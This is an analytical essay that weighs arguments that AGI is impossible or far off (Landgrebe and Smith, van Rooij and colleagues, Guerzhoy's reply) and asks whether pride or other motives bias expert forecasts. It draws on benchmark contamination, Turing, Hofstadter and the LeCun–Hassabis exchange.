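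AI agents have had more trouble with open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering on their own and wrote working code, but they struggled with the research itself, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models.

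These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI must reproduce most of what neurons do. If the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, then AI has learned to write software, solve hard mathematics problems and hold a conversation with perhaps one 200th of the computation a brain performs during a human upbringing. In that case, either much of what neurons do is unnecessary for those abilities, or AI must learn them far more efficiently than brains do.

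If Carlsmith's range is right, a shortage of computing for training is no longer a good explanation for why AGI by the stricter definitions hasn't arrived. A pessimist can still argue that the brain needs its complexity for the abilities AI lacks, such as long-term memory and good judgement about research. Those may take much more computing, or an idea nobody has had yet.

None of this refutes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, because its deadline is 2043 and its definition of transformative AGI includes cheap robots. A forecaster who gave transformative AGI a 50% chance by 2043 might not have expected it by 2026 either. The two forecasts differ more about what should happen before 2043, such as how soon an AI that can do most office work will cost less than $25 an hour.

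## Arguments that complexity makes AGI impossible

If AGI is impossible, estimates of the brain's computing power are no use for predicting when it will arrive. Some researchers claim to have mathematical proof that people won't build it. One argument is that nobody can model a system as complex as the brain. Another is that a computer would need an absurdly long time to learn to behave like a person.

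### Why a model of the brain may be out of reach

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI would need an adequate mathematical model of the human brain, and that nobody can make one because the brain is a complex system. Faster computers wouldn't help, because they would have no better model to run. They accept that the brain obeys physical laws, and don't appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics, but deny that anyone can use those laws to predict what the brain will do.

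In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) use ergodicity to argue that nobody can model a complex system adequately. A process is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average over all possible runs. Rolling a die is ergodic, because a million rolls by one person and one roll each by a million people will both average close to 3.5.

They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin flip multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average over all possible results is:

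$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 = 1.05$$

So a player's expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth per round is therefore:

$$\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$$

This is a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, players should end up with about £13,000 on average, but the typical player ends up with 52 pence. A few enormous winners account for the difference.

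Landgrebe and Smith think the same kind of gap undermines machine learning. Developers train a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x<sub>i</sub>* is an input, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct output, *n* is the number of examples and *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong answer. A low average error on the examples suggests that the model will do well on new cases if both come from the same source. If the world has changed since the examples were collected, there is no longer any mathematical guarantee. For example, a model trained on house prices from before a crash may be badly wrong afterwards. Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its surroundings always change in this way, so no set of examples can be adequate.

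They are right that the guarantee disappears, but a model may still work without it. People have no guarantee either when they apply their experience to a new job or country, and they often manage well.

Some non-ergodic processes are also easy to learn. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone takes out one coin and tosses it forever. The average over all possible runs is 50% heads, but each run settles at 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet a simple program could almost always identify the coin within ten tosses, and would then predict nine out of ten tosses correctly.

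Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, which they say lack recurring patterns. Their argument depends more on this claim about patterns than on ergodicity, and the claim is too strong. Language models couldn't write fluent essays if language didn't have many recurring patterns. Landgrebe and Smith accept that these models capture part of language, including most of its grammar, so the disagreement is about how much a partial model can do.

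### Whether the argument proves too much

In their 2026 paper, complex systems include "all organisms and also all of inanimate nature". If nobody could usefully model such systems, much of engineering would be impossible too. But astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, and airliners fly safely through turbulence that nobody can calculate exactly.

Landgrebe and Smith can answer that they allow for partial and approximate models for limited purposes. But then it isn't clear what they mean by an "adequate" model. If they mean an exact model, engineers rarely need one. If they mean a model good enough for the job, they have to show that AGI needs a better model than anyone can make, and the brain's complexity doesn't show that.

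In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a detailed reply to their book, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) objects that AGI has to do what human intelligence does but doesn't have to copy the brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the steps of a process, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. For example, different methods of sorting a list of names all produce the same list.

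He also points out that there is no standard human brain to copy. People differ greatly in ability, and a machine would only have to fall within that range.

Landgrebe and Smith write in their book that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have that reliability, and that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

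He adds that a model is useful partly because it leaves things out. A hot-air balloon pilot doesn't need to know where each atom of gas is, and would find the information distracting. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition, a mind with a perfect model of the world wouldn't need intelligence.

The human brain is a problem for the argument. Landgrebe and Smith say that it can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. So a physical object copes with a world that they think no model can capture. If the brain does this without a complete model, a machine may not need one either.

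Those who argue that complexity makes AGI impossible could reply that brains aren't computers, so a program may be unable to do what a brain does. That may be true, but they need an independent reason to believe it. The claim that people cope without preparation is also misleading. A child takes years to learn to hold a conversation, using a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years.

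Landgrebe and Smith also argue that intelligence requires the whole system, because drugs and diseases that disturb part of the brain can badly impair thinking. Cutting one cable can make an airliner crash, but that doesn't show that every flying machine needs that cable. Some children also learn to speak and reason well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain to treat severe epilepsy.

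### Arguments that AGI must be possible

Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they criticise attempts to prove that AGI is possible. One such attempt relies on the universal approximation theorem. In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a neural network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network should be able to imitate it.

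Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and that developers still have to find it by training. They are right, so the theorem does not prove that AGI is achievable.

They also object that the theorem covers a fixed function over a fixed range of inputs, while real life keeps producing new kinds of situations. But a fixed rule can respond to change if its input includes what has happened before. The program that identifies the coin never changes, but its predictions depend on the tosses so far. Similarly, a learning rule can stay the same while the system learns new things.

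A second attempt starts from a 1985 proposal by the physicist David Deutsch that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because ordinary computers can't meet his strict standard for simulating quantum systems. If he is right and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could simulate it.

Landgrebe and Smith make three replies:

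- **Deutsch's principle is unproven.** This is true, although the argument for AGI doesn't need anything as strong as a perfect simulation.
- **Nobody could set up the simulation.** It would require the equations and starting state for roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, along with everything around them that affects the brain. This is a serious objection to copying a brain atom by atom, but it doesn't apply to other ways of building AGI.
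- **A perfect simulation of one brain still couldn't predict an open environment.** But people can't predict it either. A simulated person who was as capable as the original would count as AGI by most definitions, however often the future surprised them.

The second reply also shows that the argument has weakened. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In the 2026 paper, they say that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, and that their claim is about the "in-practice unobtainability" of the necessary models. Engineers might never get those models, but that is a prediction about what engineers can achieve, not a mathematical proof.

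### Not yet and not ever

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith confuse two claims throughout their book. They repeatedly say that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model complex systems, then conclude that no mathematics ever will.

They compare their result to the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist, because its existence would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that the book contains no comparable proof about complex systems.

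Landgrebe and Smith consider whether new mathematics might help, but reply that it would have to be a greater advance than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Feynman and Heisenberg thought it would never happen. These are reasons to expect a long wait. But nobody could have described calculus before it was invented, and eminent scientists have been wrong about what their successors would discover.

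Rapaport also checked one of their sources, a textbook on complex systems by Stefan Thurner and colleagues. It describes complex systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that people will never understand them.

The comparison of AGI to a perpetual motion machine fails because such a machine would violate well-tested laws of physics, whereas nobody has identified a law that AGI would violate. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough.

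In 2023, he wrote that language models only appeared to understand language, and that AGI might have to combine them with programs that reason explicitly about common sense. But he saw no proof that the missing abilities were beyond computers.

One of the book's more specific claims has held up poorly. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models now respond appropriately in most everyday conversations. They still make mistakes, but people also misunderstand one another and miss puns.

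### What benchmark scores can show

People who think AGI is possible often cite AI models' rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these scores are unreliable. One reason is contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer without being able to work it out.

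Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in published software. Leading models scored around 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting scores on the test, partly because models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the whole benchmark. Some of these had tests that rejected working solutions, which would make a model's score too low, though contamination may have raised scores on other problems.

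A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses longer and harder tasks and is designed to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out in September 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith warn that some of this gap comes from the harder tasks. The 23% is for tasks that use public code, and models scored even lower on private code from start-ups.

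Scores on the newer test rose within months. OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about three months after the test came out. OpenAI ran the test with its own tools, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and contamination may have contributed to the rise. But the early score was not a limit on what language models could do.

The problems extend beyond programming tests. When researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which suggests that the question was in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in every setting. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result.

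Landgrebe and Smith see these as examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They conclude that benchmarks don't establish general intelligence, but concede that it "would of course be a mistake" to treat flawed benchmarks as proof that AGI is impossible.

They do make a testable prediction, that machines will fail at whatever is missing from their training data if developers can't train on a test and its questions keep changing. As early evidence, they cite a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, in which models that reason step by step failed at harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But such puzzles have fixed rules, so failing at them is weak evidence about coping with a changing world.

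The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are a better test, although they are much simpler than the real world. Scores on them have risen rapidly, which counts against the prediction.

### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person can exist. But they argue that nobody can find it by learning from data in any practical amount of time.

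They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program *A*, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that meets this condition:

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here *s* is a situation, *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of things a person might do in it, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. *ε(n)* is the margin by which the program has to beat chance, where *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin can be tiny, and Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

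They argue that even this easy version is "intractable", which means that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. For a situation of length 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. Each extra unit of length doubles the second number.

Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to look at a stream of questions with yes-or-no answers and decide whether a small, fast program can predict every answer or no program of that size can do noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result which implies that this is extremely hard. A fast method would also solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast method.

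Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method, and show how someone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the questions and answers as if they were situations and human behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on new questions.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

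Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, can't have a method for building human-like AI, because it would quickly solve a problem thought to have no fast solution. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" and expect careful tests to reveal large differences from people. They don't think engineers could build a mind one ability at a time either, because combining the abilities would also be intractable.

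### Guerzhoy's reply

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the gap in the proof is in its first step. The questions and answers in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, but human behaviour is much more restricted. For example, a record of people playing chess consists almost entirely of legal moves. A learning method could therefore fail on artificial data that no person would produce and still work well on human behaviour.

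A computer can quickly calculate a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a message into a string of digits, but nobody knows a practical way to learn the pattern from examples. Turing's small program with unpredictable replies is an earlier example of the same difficulty. Everyday human behavior, such as ordering lunch or comforting a friend, doesn't involve this kind of scrambling.

Guerzhoy applies the proof to a different task to show that it must contain an error. Replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, leaves every step of the mathematics the same. The proof would then show that computers can't learn to label those photographs, which they have done well since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

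The proof shows that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't follow that human behaviour is one of them. Similarly, there may be no fast method for solving every timetabling problem, but a school with three teachers can still plan its week.

Language models are further evidence that van Rooij and colleagues have misapplied their theorem. In the theorem's terms, a piece of text is a situation, and the next word a person writes is a behaviour. Models produce plausible next words far more often than chance, even in texts that nobody has written before, while Dr Ingenia only had to beat chance by a tiny margin. A defender can say that writing is a small part of human behaviour, although van Rooij and colleagues also apply their conclusion to single abilities such as language. A defender can also say that the theorem concerns what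 happens as situations get longer.

Guerzhoy considers one way to repair the proof, which is to argue that people can follow any algorithm, so human behaviour includes patterns that are too hard to learn. But people have small working memories and need pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include what they write down, learning their behaviour becomes much easier. If the data leave it out, the learner's failure is unsurprising, just as nobody could predict a coded message without the key.

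A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is best for all possible patterns, but a method can learn the patterns that actually occur very well. For example, networks with a structure suited to images improved rapidly on ImageNet.

Children learn to behave like people within a few years, so the task must be manageable for a learner with the right starting structure. This doesn't show how engineers can find such a structure, and the search for it may be why evolution took so long.

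Guerzhoy doesn't claim that AGI is achievable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable, and he accepts that people might never discover the inductive biases it needs.

Van Rooij and Guest have since urged psychologists to regard AI systems as decoys that can't scale up to human thought. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses the 2024 proof as an example of how precise definitions help to find mistakes. To settle the disagreement in their favour, van Rooij and her colleagues would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and prove that this particular pattern is too hard to learn. Nobody has a description anywhere near precise enough.

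### Why the size of a program matters

Van Rooij and colleagues are right that it isn't enough for a suitable program to exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) by considering a program that passes for human in typed conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table.

If a Turing test conversation has a maximum length, it can go only a finite number of ways. Someone could in principle list them all, with a sensible reply to each, so a program that passes the test must exist. Arguments about what computers can never calculate, such as those based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, therefore can't rule out such a program.

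But nobody could build it. With 26 letters and a space, the number of possible texts of 1,000 characters is:

$$27^{1000} \approx 10^{1431}$$

The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Anyone who says that no program could pass such a test must therefore mean that no program of a practical size could. An optimist also has to show that a program of practical size exists, because the network that the universal approximation theorem guarantees might be as large as Aaronson's table.

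The human brain is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require anything so large. A record of the strength of every synapse would fit on a few large hard drives. A working simulation would need more detail, perhaps much more, but nothing close to 10<sup>1431</sup> entries. Unless the brain does something that no computer can imitate, a generally intelligent program of a practical size probably exists. Neither Landgrebe and Smith's argument nor the 2024 proof shows how long engineers would take to find it.

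## The charge of pride

The arguments that AGI is impossible have serious gaps, yet many intelligent people find them convincing. Pride is one possible reason.

### Turing on feeling superior

Turing answers nine objections to thinking machines in his 1950 paper. One, which he calls the "Heads in the Sand" objection, holds that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't exist. Turing admits that people seldom put it so openly, but he thinks it affects most of those who consider the question. People like to believe that humans are "in some subtle way superior" to the rest of creation, and would most like proof that humans are necessarily superior, because then they could never lose their position. He expects intellectuals to feel this most strongly, since they value thinking more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it.

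Turing doesn't refute the objection, because it contains a wish but no argument. He says consolation would be more appropriate and suggests looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

He treats the objection from Gödel's theorem differently. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules powerful enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. By similar reasoning, for any machine that answers questions, there is a question it will get wrong or never answer. Some people conclude from this that human minds are superior to all machines.

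Turing first replies that nobody has proved that human minds are free of such limits. He then discusses the "feeling of superiority" that people get from catching a machine out. He thinks the feeling is genuine but not very important, because people often give wrong answers too. They have also beaten only one machine, and a different machine might get that question right. His first reply would work just as well against someone who felt no superiority.

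Turing also offers an explanation of disbelief that has nothing to do with pride. People in 1950 had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and useless for anything but one narrow purpose, and naturally concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing thought that most claims about what a machine could never do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream, came from this kind of generalisation. The generalisation was mistaken because those machines had very little storage and weren't a fair sample of possible machines.

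### Whom Turing was mocking

Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, argues that Turing was mocking intellectuals in positions of power rather than humanity as a whole. His evidence includes a 1947 lecture in which Turing divided the people who would work with a new computer into "masters", who would plan its programs, and "servants", who would feed it cards. Turing expected the computer to eventually do both jobs. But he warned that the masters might refuse to give up their work, and would then surround it with mystery and make excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish".

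A few months earlier, two senior scientists had written to *The Times* to object to the phrase "electronic brain". One of them was Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the director of the laboratory where Turing worked. He wrote that machines could at most imitate the unconscious, automatic part of the brain and would "in no way replace thought".

According to Gonçalves, Turing was accusing these people of protecting their jobs and status. This reading fits the 1947 lecture well, as well as a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that intellectual people have "more to lose" than others if machines rival them. It fits the 1950 paper less well, because there Turing says the feeling affects most people who think about the matter. In a 1951 radio broadcast, he said that if machines came to think better than people, we should feel greatly humbled "as a species".

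Pride in the human species could bias anyone's forecast, but a fear of losing status should mainly bias people whose own work a machine might soon do. A translator, for example, might be too sceptical about machine translation but quite fair about self-driving cars.

### Blows to human self-love

The best-known version of the charge comes from psychoanalysis. Freud's *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (1920, translated from a 1917 essay) describes three blows that science has dealt to humanity's self-love. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people are descended from animals. Freud argued that psychoanalysis dealt the third and most painful blow by showing that much of mental life is unconscious, so the ego "is not master in its own house".

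In 1967, the historian Bruce Mazlish added a fourth blow in his article *The Fourth Discontinuity*. Each of the earlier blows had removed a supposed break in nature, such as the one between people and animals. Mazlish argued that people still believed in a break between themselves and machines. He expected that they would have to give up this belief too, and thought their reluctance to do so explained much of the distrust of technology.

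Freud and Mazlish chose only cases in which people claimed a special place and were wrong, so the three past errors on the list are weak evidence that people are wrong again. A fair list would include claims to be special that have held up. For example, researchers spent decades trying to teach apes to sign, and no ape has learned a language with grammar anything like a four-year-old's.

Pride doesn't explain the first case very well either. In medieval cosmology the centre of the universe was its lowest point, and Dante put hell there. Astronomers also had a good reason to doubt Copernicus. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year, and nobody managed to measure such a shift until 1838. Wounded pride may still have played a part, but we can't infer that it did just because the doubters were wrong.

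Freud used the same charge to defend his own work. He wrote that it was no wonder the ego "obstinately refuses to believe" in psychoanalysis, which hurts its pride. His essay rests on the libido theory, which holds that neuroses are diseases of the sexual function. Most psychologists now reject that theory for lack of evidence. Wounded pride could make people reject a false theory as easily as a true one, so people's offense at a theory is not evidence for it.

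### The AI effect

Critics who suspect pride often point to the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Turing described an early form of it. If he explained how a machine might do something supposedly impossible for machines, people weren't impressed, because they thought any mechanical method must be "really rather base". In the 1970s, the computer scientist Larry Tesler said more generally that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

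Someone who always reacts this way will never think AGI is any closer, because they stop counting each ability as soon as a machine acquires it, and so count only the abilities that machines still lack.

But it can be reasonable to drop a test after a machine passes it. People used to think that excellent chess required general intelligence, because the only excellent players were people. Then engineers built machines that won by searching millions of positions a second and couldn't do anything else, which showed that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence.

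The AI effect is therefore weak evidence of pride by itself. It is stronger evidence if someone drops a test but cannot say what the machine still lacks, or would have accepted the same performance from a person as proof of general intelligence. Someone who was wrong that chess needed general intelligence should be less confident the next time they say that about another task, even if they had good reasons for dropping chess as a test.

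### Hofstadter's change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is an unusually well-documented case, because for decades he has said publicly how he hoped things would turn out. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess if chess was all it could do. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He didn't think AGI was impossible, and much of the book is about how a mind could arise from mechanical parts.

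IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match without having general intelligence. Hofstadter had already changed his view in 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings. This looks like the AI effect, and Hofstadter had helped to make Tesler's remark famous by printing a version of it in his book. But he was also correcting a false premise.

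Music upset Hofstadter more. In the 1990s, the composer David Cope's program wrote pieces in the style of Chopin, and an audience at a leading American music school mistook one for real Chopin. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and Hofstadter's former student, writes in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* that he mainly feared that creativity and emotion would prove too easy to produce, and that this would diminish the human minds he most admired, rather than that machines would become dangerous.

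In 2018, Hofstadter published an essay in *The Atlantic* about the failings of Google Translate. He admitted that he would be shaken and deeply sad if machines ever made human translators obsolete, which gave him a strong motive to find fault. But that motive doesn't invalidate his examples, which anyone could check. In one, a couple has "his car and her car". The French word for "his" or "her" depends on the thing owned rather than the owner, so the program's translation didn't distinguish between the two cars.

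In a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter said he had always thought human-level AI was possible in principle but very far off. Recent systems, including language models, had convinced him that machines might soon surpass people. He found this traumatic and said it made him feel diminished.

His case shows that an expert can both want machines to fall short and expect them to do so for a long time, but it doesn't show that the wish caused the expectation. Many AI researchers in the 1980s and 1990s would have been delighted to build AGI but thought it was far off. And when the evidence changed, Hofstadter accepted a conclusion he hated. Pride may have delayed his change of mind, but nobody can tell by how much, because nobody knows what he would have thought without it.

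### Praise of the brain on both sides

If admiration for the human mind leads people to forecast artificial general intelligence later, the brain's greatest admirers should tend to give the latest forecasts. A public quarrel in December 2025 shows that individuals may not fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion".

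Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He said that brains are extremely general and are, so far, "the most exquisite and complex phenomena we know of in the universe".

Someone arguing that AGI is improbable could say the first half of that sentence, but Hassabis drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks that brains and large AI models are both approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any calculation, and that such systems could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He considers the brain an extraordinary example of something engineers can also build.

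LeCun answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They argue that even if a brain could compute anything in theory, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also argue that people think their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. LeCun and his co-authors suspect that people confuse human intelligence with general intelligence partly because of an "urge for self-flattery".

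Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. They say he isn't objectively good at chess, because an ordinary computer can easily beat him, and that he only seems good because other people are worse. Hassabis had already responded to this point in December. He said that Carlsen's brain evolved for hunting and gathering, and that it is amazing people could invent chess at all, let alone jumbo jets.

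Hassabis has the stronger argument in this exchange. Being general means being able to do many different things, and a person can do that without doing any of them as well as possible. Goldfeder and his colleagues are right that no finite mind can handle every problem, but AGI doesn't have to. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, it only has to match a well-educated adult, whether or not "general" is a good word for that adult's abilities.

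LeCun's side accuses people who believe in AGI of pride. It says that vanity makes them think the human mind is general, and therefore that a general machine is a sensible goal. LeCun also called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional".

Both men stressed the limits of existing AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis called the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI, while LeCun said that large language models would never achieve humanlike intelligence. But Hassabis also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, according to Slashdot's *AI Luminaries Clash At Davos Over How Close Human-Level Intelligence Really Is*. He praises the brain more highly than LeCun does, yet he is more hopeful about AGI. That is the opposite of what we would expect if admiration for the brain made people more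 doubtful about AGI, although two people can't disprove a general tendency.

### Money, fear and the wish to make history

Other motives push people towards early forecasts. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, writes that big AI companies have used the story of a quest for AGI to win investment, fascinate technology reporters and charm policymakers. The story is more useful to the companies if AGI seems close, since few investors would pay billions for something that might arrive in 2120.

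Pride can have the same effect as money. A researcher who hopes to be remembered for building the first AGI needs it to arrive before they retire. Fear can bias forecasts in either direction. Someone who dreads AGI may refuse to believe in it, as Turing thought, or may dwell on it so much that it seems close. The careers of people who work on preventing AI disasters also depend partly on others taking the danger seriously.

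*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys the reasons people give for doubting that advanced AI is dangerous. That is a separate question from whether AGI is near, since someone can expect AGI to arrive soon and be safe. Yampolskiy gives most weight to conflicts of interest. AI researchers and executives have salaries, reputations and stock options that depend on their work being allowed to continue. This gives them a reason to play down the danger, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes, but the stock options give them no reason to say that AGI is far off.

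Yampolskiy's survey also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, whose view is closer to the charge of pride. Baum suggests that machines able to outperform people could threaten "people's sense of self-worth", and that some people may therefore reject information about such machines even if it is true. This is plausible, but Baum offers it only as a possibility, and the survey gives no data on how often it happens.

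Critics often complain that surveys of this kind explain why opponents disagree instead of answering their arguments. Yampolskiy gives some grounds for this complaint. He compares the more extreme sceptics to people who deny climate change, and writes that an intelligent person can hardly read the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. He lists several arguments only by nickname, such as "Einstein's Cat" and "Emus", because he considers them too weak to describe. He also appeals to a consensus among AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. Yet when sceptics argue that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that truth isn't decided by a vote.

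Yampolskiy does call the sceptics smart and ethical, and he answers many of their objections directly. He also admits that the evidence of risk from future systems is weaker than the evidence about existing ones.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) promise at the start to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". They later write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive, and invite readers to consider the question on both sides. The later statement is more defensible, because they had collected people's arguments, and one can seldom tell from an argument why someone accepted it.

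### How much a motive should count

A known motive can change how much someone's opinion is worth as evidence, which can be measured with a likelihood ratio. Suppose an unbiased expert has to say whether AGI will arrive early or late, meaning before or after some date, and is right 80% of the time in either case. The expert will say "late" with a probability of 80% if AGI will arrive late and 20% if it will arrive early, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Someone who starts with even odds and hears "late" should raise the probability of a late arrival from 50% to 80%.

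Now suppose that another expert is proud of human thought and reluctant to say "early". This expert says "late" 95% of the time when AGI will arrive late and 60% of the time when it will arrive early:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.60} \approx 1.6$$

Hearing "late" from this expert should raise the probability of a late arrival only to about 61%, but the opinion is still weak evidence for one. A critic who proves that an expert is biased has shown that other people should mostly ignore the opinion, but not that they should treat it as evidence that AGI is near.

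The proud expert's opinion is worth more when it goes against the bias. This expert says "early" 40% of the time when AGI will arrive early, but only 5% of the time when it won't:

$$\frac{0.40}{0.05} = 8$$

Someone who started at even odds should then think an early arrival about 89% likely, compared with 80% after hearing the same thing from the unbiased expert. By this reasoning, Hofstadter's change of mind in 2023 was more informative than a similar statement from someone who had always looked forward to AGI. Hassabis's remark that AI was "nowhere near" AGI also deserved some extra weight, since he runs a company trying to build it.

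I made up these percentages, so they only illustrate the method.

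## Experiments on pride and judgements of machines

Psychologists have tested parts of the claim that pride biases people's views of AI. They have shown people pictures of robots, articles about AI, or art with different labels, then asked them how they felt about machines or about being human. Hardly any asked when AGI will arrive, so the claim that pride makes people predict a later date relies on an inference from their attitudes.

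### From a wish to a belief

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants. In 1990, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to believe something look for reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, and usually give up the belief if they can't find any. But their wishes affect which facts they remember and how hard they look for flaws in the evidence.

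Kunda had tested this with coffee drinkers. Men and women read an article that linked caffeine to a serious disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, who weren't at risk, or among women when the article described the disease as mild.

Someone who wanted AGI to be far off could conveniently cite the brain's complexity, because the brain really is complex and respected scientists often mention it. An investor who wants AGI to arrive soon can use rising benchmark scores in the same way. Kunda's work makes it plausible that pride affects forecasts, but researchers still have to find out whether it does.

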